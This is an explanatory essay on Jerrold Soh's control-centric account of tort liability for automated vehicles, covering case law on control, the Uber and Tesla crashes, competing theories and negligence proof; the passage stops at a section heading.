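# Jerrold Soh's control-centric account of tort liability for automated vehicles

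## From the driver to whoever controls the risk

Tort law is the part of private law that governs when someone who harms another person must pay compensation. After a road accident, victims and their lawyers usually look first to a driver. But an automated vehicle, which software can drive, may have nobody at the wheel, and nobody can sue the software. One response is Jerrold Soh's control-centric account, which holds that liability for road accidents has always followed control, that drivers are liable because they control the vehicle, and that a company or a person can control a vehicle in the legal sense without driving it.

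Jerrold Soh, an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University, set out the control-centric account in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* (2021), cited as (2021) 26 *Torts Law Journal* 221, though Soh's CV (2026) gives the volume as 16. The CV also lists degrees in law and economics from the National University of Singapore, a master's from Harvard Law School, and research that applies computational methods to law.

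Soh begins with the puzzle that those who would adapt existing accident law to automated vehicles and those who would replace it both consider it "driver-centric". In 2016 Australia's National Transport Commission, which leads the country's work on rules for automated vehicles, quoted a law firm's view that the common law on road accidents was robust enough to adapt, particularly if government and industry clarified what "driver" and "control" mean. The Commission later decided that whenever an automated driving system (the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task) is switched on, the law should treat the company that certified it as the one in control. Many legal scholars, meanwhile, wanted to replace the existing law, for instance by making manufacturers pay for accidents as a cost of their enterprise. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated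 vehicles* page, current Australian laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads outside trials, and the government is still developing a safety law that would make a certified corporation responsible for each driving system.

Most of the law that the scholars want to replace is negligence law, under which a victim must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. When Soh wrote, this was the rule for road accidents in Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and several Australian states. Under strict liability, common in continental Europe, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the defendant caused the accident. A no-fault scheme such as New Zealand's requires neither. It pays because an injury happened, and who was driving may not matter.

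### Why drivers pay

Soh distinguishes two ways in which accident law is "driver-centric". Tort law makes drivers liable, and statutes later required drivers and vehicle owners to insure. Because of the insurance requirement, victims tend to claim against the driver first, possibly even when a manufacturing defect caused the crash.

When cars began to replace horses, there was no separate law of the automobile. Courts read "riding" and "driving", words for what people did with horses, to cover cars too, and American judges insisted almost without exception that the negligence rules of the horse-and-buggy days applied unchanged. In the 1919 fifth edition of his treatise *The Law of Automobiles*, Xenophon Huddy stated the resulting rule that liability for operating a motor vehicle falls on the person having "control" of its movements, primarily the chauffeur. The chauffeur's employer might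 also be liable, under what lawyers now call vicarious liability, where one person answers for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee. Huddy added that a court could impute the driver's negligence to someone who had control but was neither the employer nor the owner of the car.

The passage strongly supports Soh's argument because a practitioners' text separated the controller from the driver a century before driverless taxis. But it doesn't fully support his definition of control, because Huddy wrote about control over the vehicle's movements and Soh's definition concerns control over risks.

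The Road Traffic Act 1930 required motorists in Britain to insure, because victims had been winning expensive negligence suits and then finding that the driver had no money, and charitable funds had been paying much of the cost of the injuries. The Act did not change the test of liability, so victims still had to prove negligence.

However, the two layers did not stay separate. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a reasonably competent motorist, which a learner cannot meet. Lord Denning suggested in the same case that, since the Road Traffic Acts, judges had become more willing to find drivers negligent, even without fault, because doing so suited the policy of compulsory insurance. The tort scholar James Goudkamp goes further in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, arguing that judges continued to speak of reasonable care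 while raising the standard for motorists until it came close to liability regardless of fault. He calls this "stretching", a term he borrows from Patrick Atiyah, and cites a 1984 report in which the New South Wales Law Reform Commission concluded that relatively few defendants would be liable if courts strictly applied the standards of ordinary road users.

This history complicates the claim that control explains why drivers pay. Soh supports the claim partly on moral grounds, arguing that the more a rational agent controls an action, the more the action reflects that agent's intentions and beliefs, and the fairer it is to hold the agent responsible. That reasoning applies poorly to a learner who cannot yet handle a car, and the insurer's ability to pay has nothing to do with control. Soh partly concedes the point, citing Goudkamp's finding that courts held drivers liable on little or no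 evidence of moral blame. The history is less of a problem for his economic argument, that the driver is the person who can avoid the accident most cheaply. Insurance may explain how demanding the standard became, but drivers were already the usual defendants before anyone had to insure, and control remains a plausible reason for that.

### Driving as a bundle of tasks

If liability follows control, it matters what a driver controls. The standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). It divides driving into strategic tasks (planning a destination and the stops on the way), operational tasks (steering, braking, watching the road) and tactical tasks (responding to events, changing lanes). Operational and tactical tasks together form the "dynamic driving task", and the SAE levels of automation measure only how much of that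 task the machine performs. Level 0 means no automation. At Levels 1 and 2 the technology supports a human driver, who must supervise it. From Level 3 the system drives, though at Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle may request help but keeps driving if nobody responds, and a Level 5 vehicle never needs a human. Soh treats only vehicles at Level 3 or above as truly automated.

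On Soh's account, a person can be more or less of a driver. Automatic transmission took over the clutch and the gear shift long ago, and nobody thinks the person in the seat stopped driving. If software sets the speed while a human steers, Soh would say the human drives the vehicle's direction and the software drives its speed.

J3016 is expressly not meant as a legal definition. But several Australian road traffic statutes also define driving as being "in control of" a vehicle, and the leading case, *Tink v Francis* (1983), requires some control of the force that would make the car move. If a person controls the software and the software controls that force, whether the person is in control of the vehicle depends on what lawyers mean by "control".

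### Control of objects and control of risks

In engineering, someone controls a system when the inputs they choose produce the outputs they want. For example, turning the steering wheel to a given angle sends the car in a given direction. If a defect in the differential made the front axle turn at random regardless of the driver's steering, nobody would control the car's direction. Physical control of a vehicle is control in this sense, and means directly determining its speed and direction. Soh accepts that no human has physical control while an automated driving system is driving.

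Soh defines legal control as being in a position to determine the risks of harm that a thing or a person poses to others. He calls these risks "metaphysical", a term he doesn't define but contrasts with physical variables such as speed and heading. A risk is a possibility of harm, so people can't physically handle it, but their decisions can raise or lower it. For example, a company that skips a round of testing makes a collision more likely without changing the course of any particular car.

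The driver of an ordinary car has physical control and, because of it, legal control. But a person can have one without the other. Someone might physically control a feature of the vehicle that has no bearing on safety, while an employer can determine risks through an employee who does all the physical work. For Soh, it also does not matter if the thing under control behaves unpredictably. Horses do, and the law readily holds carriage drivers liable.

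Soh says that tort judges already use "control" in this sense, and he draws his evidence from several areas of law. The case closest to his definition is *Perre v Apand* (1999), in the High Court of Australia. Apand, which was running a potato-growing experiment, carelessly supplied the Sparnon family's farm with seed potatoes that introduced bacterial wilt. Western Australian regulations then barred imports of potatoes from neighbouring farms as well, and the Perres, who farmed nearby, lost money although their own crop was never said to be diseased. Although the Sparnons had planted the seed and a government had imposed the ban, the court held that Apand owed the Perres a duty of care. Justice McHugh reasoned that Apand had controlled the experiment and its location, and therefore the relevant risk to the Perres' business.

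*Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994) concerned a fire that spread from premises the port authority controlled and damaged the plaintiff's goods. The majority found "a central element of control" in cases where an occupier uses its control of premises to carry on a dangerous activity, or to let someone else do so, and so exposes people without that control to a foreseeable danger. The judgment also made the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a separate and stricter rule about dangerous escapes from land, part of the Australian law of negligence. Soh adds the ordinary duty that occupiers owe to visitors, which Australian and Singaporean judges have also tied to control of the premises.

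His other two main cases involve control over people. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour board hired out a crane driver to another firm, and the driver negligently caused harm. The board remained vicariously liable because control over how he drove the crane had never passed to the hirer. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, a later English case, the court held a council vicariously liable for sexual abuse by foster parents with whom it had placed a child. The foster parents ran their own household and handled most of the daily care without immediate supervision. But the council approved, inspected and supervised them and could remove the child, and Lord Reed considered that these powers gave it significant control over what they did and how they did it.

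### One doctrine or several uses of a word

Soh draws a single principle from these cases, that what counts is being in a position to determine risks, but control plays a different role in each group of decisions. In *Perre* it helped to establish that Apand owed a duty to take reasonable care. In *Burnie* it helped to justify a more demanding "non-delegable duty", which requires the defendant to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. In *Mersey Docks* and *Armes* it served to transfer one party's liability to another who may have done nothing wrong, and English judges treat it as only one of five policy factors in deciding whether such a transfer is fair. The harbour board in *Mersey Docks* also kept authority over how a man operated a machine, which is much closer to the everyday meaning of control than influence over an abstract risk is.

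The cases seem to use control in several related ways rather than as a single doctrine. *Perre* and *Burnie* provide most of the support Soh needs, because the judges in both expressly referred to risk or danger as well as control. The vicarious liability cases help him more narrowly, by showing that a court can find control even where the defendant did not direct each physical act.

His definition is also very wide. Read literally, it would give the Western Australian government control in *Perre*, since its import ban turned a diseased field into a loss for the neighbours. Soh would presumably answer that one must identify the particular conduct that created the risk and then ask who could determine that conduct. That is sensible, but who has control would then depend largely on a judgment about which contributions to a risk matter, and less on the definition itself.

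Soh's argument from vicarious liability has weakened since he wrote, at least in Australia. *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned a Catholic priest who sexually abused a five-year-old boy in 1971 during pastoral visits to the boy's home. The priest was not an employee, but church law gave the bishop at least as much control over him as an employer would have had. The lower courts relied partly on that control in holding the diocese vicariously liable. The High Court reversed them. Six of the seven judges refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships that merely resemble employment, as Neil Foster (2024) noted in *HCA on Vicarious Liability of bishop for priests*.

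The reasoning undermines Soh's account more than the result does. According to the joint judgment, terms that imply fault or risk, including "control", are out of place when a court decides whether someone is vicariously liable, because the doctrine attributes one person's liability to another without asking who was at fault. That rejects both halves of his definition for vicarious liability. *Mersey Docks* is easier to reconcile with Australian law than *Armes*, since the crane driver plainly had an employer and the dispute was over whether the hirer had taken the board's place in that role. *Armes*, Soh's best analogy for a machine that makes its own decisions under somebody's supervision, is the kind of case that Australian law now excludes, because the foster parents had no employer at all.

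Other courts have not followed this decision. Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) lists Canada, New Zealand, England and Wales, Ireland and Singapore as places where a relationship "akin to employment" can be enough for vicarious liability. In Australia, *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* (Gomes and Mohseni, 2025) calls for legislation to reverse the decision.

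After *Bird*, control can still matter in agency, where the law treats an agent's authorised acts as the principal's own. The High Court distinguished agency from vicarious liability and cited *Soblusky v Egan* (1960), under which a person can be "driving by his agent" when someone else handles the vehicle subject to that person's direction and control. In *Scott v Davis* (2000), the owner of an aeroplane was not liable when a pilot took it on a joyride, because the owner had not kept direction or control of it. Soh cites neither case, though *Soblusky* is about as close as the older law comes to a controller who does not drive. Applying it to software would take a further step, because an agent in law is a person.

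The non-delegable duty has meanwhile grown stronger. In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the High Court of Australia held the Maitland-Newcastle diocese liable for a priest's abuse of a thirteen-year-old in 1969, by five judges to two according to the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026). The majority held that such a duty arises where the defendant has undertaken the "care, supervision or control" of another's person or property, or is so placed as to assume a particular responsibility for its safety. To reach that result, the court overturned the part of *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) that ruled out non-delegable duties for intentional crimes. The decision moves the law towards Justice McHugh's opinion in *Lepore*, which based a school's duty on its control of its pupils. Soh had relied on that opinion while admitting that the *Lepore* majority did not share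 it.

This helps Soh less than it seems to, because the control that matters in *AA* is control over the victim or the victim's property, while his account depends on control over the source of the danger. A passenger in a driverless taxi might argue that the company running the service has undertaken to care for them, but a pedestrian hit by the taxi would find that much harder to argue.

*Bird* also illustrates that control may help to establish a duty of care in ordinary negligence, but the victim must still prove carelessness and causation. The diocese admitted that it owed a duty of care in relation to its priests' dealings with parishioners' families. The negligence claim still failed at trial, because the judge did not accept that the diocese knew, or ought to have known, of the risk at the time.

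Soh's account addresses fault-based law, and he admits that it is of little use where compensation never depends on fault. It remains somewhat relevant in mixed systems such as Victoria's, where a no-fault scheme pays most claims but seriously injured people can still sue. He relies mainly on Australian authorities and extends the argument to other common law countries only as far as their doctrines are similar. *Bird* has made that similarity harder to establish for any part of the argument that rests on *Armes*. Soh also sets aside testing frameworks, quality assurance, insurance regimes and traffic rules. The Transport Commission's idea of control belongs with those regulatory questions, and a statute that makes one corporation answerable to a regulator for a vehicle's safety does not by itself settle whom an injured person can sue.

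## Who controls an automated vehicle

Morgan argues in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that automated vehicles threaten the compensation system of England and Wales, which combines negligence with compulsory insurance. Because the vehicle is a machine, "there is no negligent driver" when it causes an accident. Soh accepts that there is no driver to blame. But if legal control means being in a position to determine the risks a vehicle poses, other people may have had it. Soh looks for them by asking where those risks come from.

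### Inside the driving system

Soh described the technology as it stood in 2020. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) collect data about the vehicle's surroundings, and software processes the data in three stages. Perception modules identify traffic lights, lane markings and pedestrians. Planning modules then select a course of action based on the state of the road and the destination, and control modules convert it into commands for the steering and brakes.

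Human decisions enter these stages in different ways. Perception often relies on a neural network, a program whose numerical settings a computer adjusts by working through many examples. But some methods of finding lane markings use only matrix algebra and need no training. Developers can also write particular behaviour into the software by hand. It is easy to tell who decided how the vehicle behaves in Soh's example, a rule that sets the desired speed to zero whenever a pedestrian appears in the vehicle's lane.

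The example depends on the modular design. Developers can instead train a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. There may then be no written rule about pedestrians, and after a crash an investigator may struggle to establish whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and produced the wrong command. This removes the most intuitive part of Soh's case but does less to weaken the rest, which concerns how developers train, test and release their software. If anything, those decisions matter more in an end-to-end system, because the choice of training examples determines much of the behavior that hand-written rules would otherwise govern. The victim would have difficulty proving which decision led to the crash.

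### Who determines which risks

Manufacturers determine the hardware's risks before anyone uses the vehicle. If badly made brakes cause a crash, the manufacturer's liability is the same whether a human or a computer applied them. A faulty sensor is a harder case. Suppose a defective lidar unit misses a pedestrian and the software, working from bad data, drives into them. Soh thinks the manufacturer undoubtedly has control even here, and that the only open question is whether the developer also contributed to the risk. Presumably the developer did if it could have made the software stop the car when one sensor disagreed with the others.

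Developers decide how extensively to train the software, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. They make these decisions long before any journey, knowing nothing about the people the vehicle will encounter.

Fleet operators act both before and during the journey. They choose which vehicles and software to use, and Soh says liability "logically follows" if an operator puts untested software on the road or installs software that doesn't suit the hardware. They can also monitor their vehicles during the journey. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise planned to do this from a control room, and the start-up Drive.ai kept staff on standby to take over the driving remotely.

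An operator must also decide whether to put a safety driver in the car. If it does, it may be vicariously liable for any accident the safety driver should have prevented, even if the software failed first. If the law recognised only a human at the wheel as a controller, an operator using the same car and software could escape this liability by leaving the seat empty, a result Soh calls absurd.

He is right that it would reward the less cautious company, but he doesn't show that existing law avoids the problem. With a safety driver, the victim can point to that person's inattention and make the employer pay for it. Without one, the victim has to prove that the operator itself was careless, perhaps in deciding that the car didn't need a driver. If good test results supported that decision, the operator might not have been careless. It would still have legal control, but it might be harder to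 sue than an operator with a safety driver.

Users come last. When Soh wrote, Tesla's Autopilot let owners choose how far the car could depart from the speed limit and how abruptly it changed lanes, with the most extreme lane-changing setting called "Mad Max". Soh argues that someone who chooses such settings should bear some, if not all, of the cost of a resulting accident. However, owners can choose only from the options the company offers, so the company also determines this risk. Autopilot was also only a Level 2 system, so its user was still a driver, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi who only enters a destination determines very little.

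These roles often overlap. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) reports American accident investigators' findings that the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that function to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". According to the police, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had most likely been streaming a television show, and the system had no means of alerting her.

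On Soh's account, Uber had legal control of these risks both as the developer that switched off the braking and as the operator that relied on one person to make up for it. Uber's later conduct supports his view. When it returned its cars to the road eight months after the crash, it limited them to 25 miles per hour and did not run them at night or in wet weather. Uber could have imposed the same limits before the crash, without anyone at the company having to steer a car.

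Vasquez also had physical control, since she could have braked. But Chesterman points out that people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive enough to take over in an emergency. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls positions like Vasquez's "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human with limited control over a complex system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Soh cites Elish to support looking beyond the nearest human.

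Soh's account only partly does this, because one of its ways of holding the company liable is vicarious liability, which requires the victim to prove first that the safety driver, the person in the crumple zone, was careless. A claim that Uber was itself negligent in disabling the brakes would not require that proof, and it fits the idea of distributed control better.

### The black box objection

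Some lawyers object that developers can't control what they don't understand. Engineers often can't explain why a neural network produced a given output, so these lawyers argue that nobody can be said to have intended or caused what the vehicle did.

Soh replies by citing the philosopher Mario Bunge, who in 1963 described a black box as a system whose responses we can relate to stimuli without regard to its internal parts. On that definition, people can control a black box without knowing how it works. Soh adds that the networks in driving systems are narrow, so one trained to recognise road signs won't start detecting lanes instead, and that engineers can learn a good deal about a network by varying its inputs and watching what changes. Finally, he argues that a developer who can't determine what the vehicle will do can still control how dangerous it is by training it for longer, testing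 it more rigorously or delaying its release.

Only the last of these replies is convincing. A developer can know that a network will output some kind of road sign without knowing that it will read a particular sign correctly in the rain, which is the knowledge that prevents accidents. Varying the inputs helps only with the cases engineers think to try. But a company that releases a system it doesn't fully understand has decided to expose other people to that uncertainty, which is control in the sense Soh defined. Opacity may even count against the developer, because it is a reason to test more. This reply only addresses control, however, and Soh concedes that opacity "precludes easy answers" on whether more care would have prevented a given crash.

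### Why people overlook the controllers

Soh returned to the subject in 2023 with an article in *Legal Studies*, which he summarised for a general audience. In *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, he explains that psychologists distinguish two ways of accounting for behaviour. A "dispositionist" explains it by the actor's character and wants, and a "situationist" by the actor's circumstances. If a student fails a test, a dispositionist blames laziness and a situationist blames a badly set test. Psychologists generally agree that people rely too much on dispositionist explanations, and Soh notes that we apply them even to objects, such as a volleyball with a face drawn on it.

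Soh argues that lawyers who say a vehicle drives "autonomously" wrongly attribute the driving to the software, as if it had a character of its own, and leave out the people who trained, sold and deployed it. Chesterman, for instance, calls a vehicle autonomous when it is "capable of taking decisions without input from the driver". That definition excludes only the driver's input, but the word "autonomous" makes it easy to forget that the developer may still have a great deal of input. SAE International rejects the word for driving systems.

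Soh finds the same pattern outside road accidents. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a limited legal personality for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. By 2020, although the technology had not become simpler, it considered this unnecessary because what AI systems do is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying, or interfering with the systems". Courts have also disagreed about whether a search company publishes the defamatory material its search engine produces. Judges who thought it didn't tended to say that web-crawling "robots" had done all the work, while those who thought it could be a publisher stressed that the company had designed the robots to do it.

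In his 2021 article, Soh argued that people control automated vehicles. His 2023 article explains why so many lawyers thought otherwise and proposes a procedure for courts. A court should first establish what the system is in technical terms, and it can fairly expect anyone who claims that the software acted autonomously to prove it. It should then look for everyone who shaped the system's behaviour and consider how much each contributed.

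Still, describing a machine as acting by itself doesn't always let people escape liability. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses the phrase "driving itself" to decide when an insurer must pay. As Goudkamp explains, a vehicle is "driving itself" under the Act when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Parliament evidently meant physical control, since on Soh's definition several companies may control a vehicle while it drives itself.

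Attribution theory also creates a difficulty for Soh. If circumstances explain much of what people do, they also explain much of what engineers do, so a programmer who missed a fault under a tight deadline looks less blameworthy. Soh accepts that courts should judge each contributor in light of their situation, and that the theory may support a move towards no-fault compensation. This is in tension with his 2021 article, in which he defended fault-based law as able to cope.

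Soh limited his 2023 argument to the AI systems of the time and did not address future machines with general human-level intelligence. He described existing systems, including large language models such as GPT, as mathematics whose behaviour depends on training data, code and the setting in which people use them. He also said they couldn't act beyond what people had programmed them to do. For example, a chatbot could announce that it would destroy humans but could take no steps towards doing so.

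Soh's description of the technology is now out of date. AI agents browse the web, write and run code, and pursue a goal through intermediate steps that no programmer specified. Soh is presumably aware of the change, since the Singapore Management University (2026) version of his CV lists him as a member, from 2026, of a Singaporean working group on legal responsibility for AI agents. His conclusion about control holds up better. People still decide what to train, what an agent may access and when to release it, and a driving system has far less freedom than a general agent because it can only move one vehicle. But the more steps a system chooses for itself, the harder it is to trace a particular injury to a particular decision by its developer.

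Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, reaches a similar view from European law. Kim prefers to speak of harm that AI "mediates" rather than causes, and warns that treating AI as autonomous leads policymakers to underestimate what people can do to prevent harm. For Kim, the main challenge is that the causes of an accident lie in the conduct of many parties. On this view, Soh's account draws attention to the people who contributed to the injury, but each of them must still be connected to it.

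### If everyone has control

The driver of an ordinary car creates risks from moment to moment by steering and braking. Soh concludes that parties along the whole supply chain create the risks of an automated vehicle, most of them in advance. This may be an advantage, since a developer with months to prepare can invest in precautions that no driver could take in the second before a crash. "In some sense, everyone is a driver", he writes, so legislators and courts have a choice they never had with ordinary cars. They can place primary liability on the manufacturer, the developer, the operator, the user or several of them together, and Soh expects them to choose according to their policy priorities.

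Soh defines control so broadly that almost everyone has it. One objection is that control then doesn't identify whom a victim should sue or who should pay. Bryant Walker Smith, an American scholar of automated driving whom Soh cites, made a related point about engineering. One can define most automatic control systems broadly enough to include a human or narrowly enough to exclude one, so the definition may decide the legal question.

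Soh argues that the law does not need to find a single controller. Because each party has a "non-trivial" amount of control, courts usually need to decide how to divide liability among those who were careless, and they can do so according to how much each contributed to the harm or the risk. Courts already divide damages between several wrongdoers, but Soh offers no scale for comparing, say, a developer that skipped a round of testing with an owner who chose "Mad Max" mode. The victim would also have to investigate several companies, and Soh notes that developers guard their designs closely.

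Control seems to determine only who is eligible to be a defendant. It rules out the passenger who just entered a destination, and it prevents a developer from pleading that the car drove itself. Choosing among the eligible parties requires other reasons, such as who can prevent accidents at the lowest cost or who can afford to pay. Soh more or less admits this when he leaves the choice to policy. But this weakens the historical claim that liability follows control, because with automated vehicles four different parties could be liable on that basis.

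The objection is weaker for driverless taxis than for private cars. Soh observes that fleet operators tend to be the technology companies that developed the software, so a single company often makes most of the important decisions. The objection is strongest when someone buys one company's car with another company's software and then adjusts the settings.

### Treating the machine as an employee

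Huberman (2021) takes almost the opposite approach in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. He takes seriously the worry that machines that learn will sometimes cause harm that nobody could have foreseen and that no designer or user caused by carelessness. Negligence law would then leave the victim to bear the loss. Huberman finds this incongruous, because a person who drives badly may have to pay, while a person who sends a machine to drive in the same way may not.

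Soh proposes treating the machine somewhat like an employee. A court would ask whether the vehicle's outward behaviour met the standard of a reasonable person in the circumstances, so the victim would not need to examine the algorithm. If the behaviour fell short, whoever deployed the vehicle would be vicariously liable, even if they had taken every care. The machine would be a "pure legal agent", able to make its deployer liable but with no rights or duties of its own.

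The deployer would be liable only for harm that is a characteristic risk of the task. Huberman relies on *Ira S Bushey* (1968), in which a drunken US coastguardsman turned some wheels on a drydock wall, causing his ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The court held the government liable because this kind of damage was a risk of running ships with crews, even though nobody could have predicted what he did. Similarly, a deployer would be liable for driving errors, but perhaps not if a car started its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and poisoned a passenger with carbon monoxide.

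Huberman's proposal would spare victims much of the investigation that Soh's approach demands, but it would require judges to regard software as capable of committing a tort. Soh criticised a seemingly similar way of thinking in 2023 because it hides the people behind the machine, whereas Huberman adopts it to hold those people liable. He expressly takes no position on whether machines have any moral status.

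Huberman's theory is no better than Soh's for identifying a defendant. He leaves open whether the deployer is the user, for whom the machine performs its task, or the distributor (designers, manufacturers and retailers). Under both theories, the defendant in a driverless taxi case would probably be the company that runs the service. For a private car, Huberman has to choose between the owner and the distributors, and like Soh he leaves that choice to policy.

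After *Bird*, the theory would also need legislation in Australia. Courts that take a broader view, such as those of England and Singapore, have so far applied vicarious liability only to relationships between people, where the victim can also sue the wrongdoer personally. A car cannot be sued, so its deployer would be liable for a wrong that no other legal person had committed.

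## How control works in a claim for negligence or a defective product

In March 2018, Walter Huang was on his way to work in Silicon Valley with his Tesla's Autopilot switched on. Near a paved area that divides the highway from an exit, the car moved left out of its lane and hit a concrete median, killing him. The driver of a second car also sued, alleging that the Tesla then bounced back into traffic and hit that car. Soh uses the two suits, *Huang v Tesla* and *Muwafi v Tesla*, to test how his account would work in court. They are useful together because Huang was supposed to be supervising the software, while the other driver had no involvement with it.

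Soh wrote before any trial and assumed, for illustration, that the claimants' allegations were true. American accident investigators found that Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes (Goldman, *Tesla settles with Apple engineer's family*) and that a game on Huang's phone had probably distracted him (Bloomberg, *Tesla Settles Over Fatal Autopilot Crash on Eve of Trial*, 2024). No court decided who was to blame. Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum the day before the trial was due to start (Associated Press, *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer*, 2024).

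Soh discusses three other cases. In *Nilsson v General Motors*, a car in self-driving mode began to change lanes, moved back and hit a motorcyclist. General Motors settled within months. In *Umeda v Tesla*, a Tesla driver in Japan was dozing when the car ahead pulled out to avoid a group of motorcyclists who had stopped after an accident. The Tesla accelerated into the group and killed one of them. In *Hudson v Tesla*, a commuter who was relaxing behind the wheel hit a stalled vehicle.

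Soh says that all these cases involved privately owned Level 2 vehicles, which a human must supervise. That is true of the Teslas. But *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2019) describes the *Nilsson* car as one that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had deployed in autonomous mode, which doesn't sound like a private Level 2 car. Suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025), so judges have had few chances to rule on the questions Soh raises.

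### Duty of care

A claimant in negligence must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Soh argues that this duty doesn't depend on whether Tesla could have foreseen that Huang's car would veer into that median. Tesla only had to foresee that someone in Huang's position might be hurt if it built the system carelessly. Tom Mackie, who has written on proving liability for automated vehicles in Australia, argues that manufacturers can't fully predict how machine-learning software will behave, even in principle. Soh thinks this unpredictability helps the claimant, because a company that knows its product may do unexpected things can easily foresee that carelessness will injure people.

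Soh deals with remoteness in the same way. A defendant is liable only for foreseeable types of harm, and physical injury is a foreseeable result of a badly built driving system. This includes injury to the driver of the second car, even if few people would have predicted the rebound.

Soh is right about this, but control has little to do with it. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people their products may physically injure. Control mattered in *Perre* because the loss was purely financial, and courts hesitate to recognise a duty to prevent such losses. It might matter more for a fleet operator that neither built nor sold the car, though a company that sends cars onto public roads would struggle to deny that it owes other road users a duty of care.

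### Inferring carelessness from the crash

It is harder to prove that Tesla was careless. Ordinarily the claimant would have to find a careless decision somewhere in the company's design and testing records. Soh suggests a shortcut called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court may infer carelessness from the accident itself. There are three conditions:

- there is no explanation of what happened;
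- such an accident does not ordinarily happen unless the defendant was careless;
- the cause of the injury was in the defendant's exclusive control.

Judges have used the doctrine in ordinary road accident cases to help victims who could not know what happened in the other vehicle.

Soh thinks a claimant with direct evidence that the driving system failed, as in *Umeda*, wouldn't need the doctrine. That seems hasty, because such evidence shows only that the software made a mistake. The claimant must still show that someone at the company failed to take reasonable care.

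On the second condition, Soh argues that a developer would find it awkward to say that its cars ordinarily drive into medians without any negligence, since it would then be admitting that they are hazardous even when carefully built. (Here he attributes the crash into a stalled vehicle to *Nilsson*, but by his own account it happened in *Hudson*.)

The developer of a Level 2 system, though, can make that admission quite comfortably. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes a warning from the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S: "Never depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path." Tesla could say that the system was bound to make mistakes and that this was why it told drivers to watch the road, but a company running taxis with nobody at the wheel could not give that explanation.

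This is also in tension with what Soh says about duty. If everyone knows that carefully built software sometimes behaves unpredictably, an unexplained swerve is weaker evidence of carelessness. A claimant could answer that some mistakes are so basic that a careful company would have caught them in testing, and that driving into a large, stationary object in daylight is plausibly one of them. But the claimant would then need evidence of what testing normally catches, which is part of the investigation the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

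The exclusive control condition is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of Soh's account. He says that because several parties have legal control, the condition does not rule out the doctrine from the start. This answers the objection that nobody controls the car, but having several controllers is normally a reason to doubt that any one of them has exclusive control.

His better argument is that the court should look only at the risk that materialised. If nobody modified the software or neglected its maintenance after the sale, whoever built it arguably had exclusive control of the risk that it would malfunction. This argument works reasonably well for Tesla, which makes both the car and the software, and less well if one company supplied the sensors and another the code. Even against Tesla, it depends on how one describes the risk. Tesla alone may have controlled the risk that the car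 would leave its lane, but Huang shared control of the risk that nobody would correct it.

The driver of the second car has a better claim to the doctrine, because that driver controlled neither risk. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California let a patient who had been unconscious during surgery rely on the doctrine against several doctors and nurses, although he couldn't say which of them had injured him. Soh doesn't cite the case, but its reasoning would suit his account, since the court required the people who shared control to explain the accident. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending the doctrine to such groups.

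Casey also thinks that inference can solve the problem of proof, but he stresses how much information modern vehicles record, whereas Soh uses the doctrine where the victim lacks information. Casey argues that a claimant does not have to find the faulty line of code, because detailed logs of what the vehicle sensed and did can serve as circumstantial evidence of fault. He concludes that existing negligence law can handle these accidents and does not need to be replaced.

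*Nilsson*, Casey's case study, also shows the limits of the idea. The Cruise car was travelling at twelve miles per hour when it abandoned a lane change because a minivan ahead had slowed down. As it moved back, it clipped Oscar Nilsson, who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking when it was not safe, and Nilsson blamed the car. People agreed on much of what had happened but still disagreed about fault. Logs are also better evidence of how a car drove than of whether its developer tested it properly, and under Soh's approach the claimant has to prove that the testing was inadequate.

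This assumes that courts know what a careful developer would do. In Australia, they weigh the probability and severity of the harm against the cost of precautions and the usefulness of the activity. Soh expects them to sympathise with victims because driving software tends to fail badly when it fails, as an early error in perception grows in later stages. But he concedes that it is still difficult to set the standard for a reasonable manufacturer, developer, operator or user. A court could compare the software with a competent human driver, with other companies' software or with what was technically possible at the time, and its choice might determine whether it attributes a crash to carelessness.

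### Connecting carelessness to the injury

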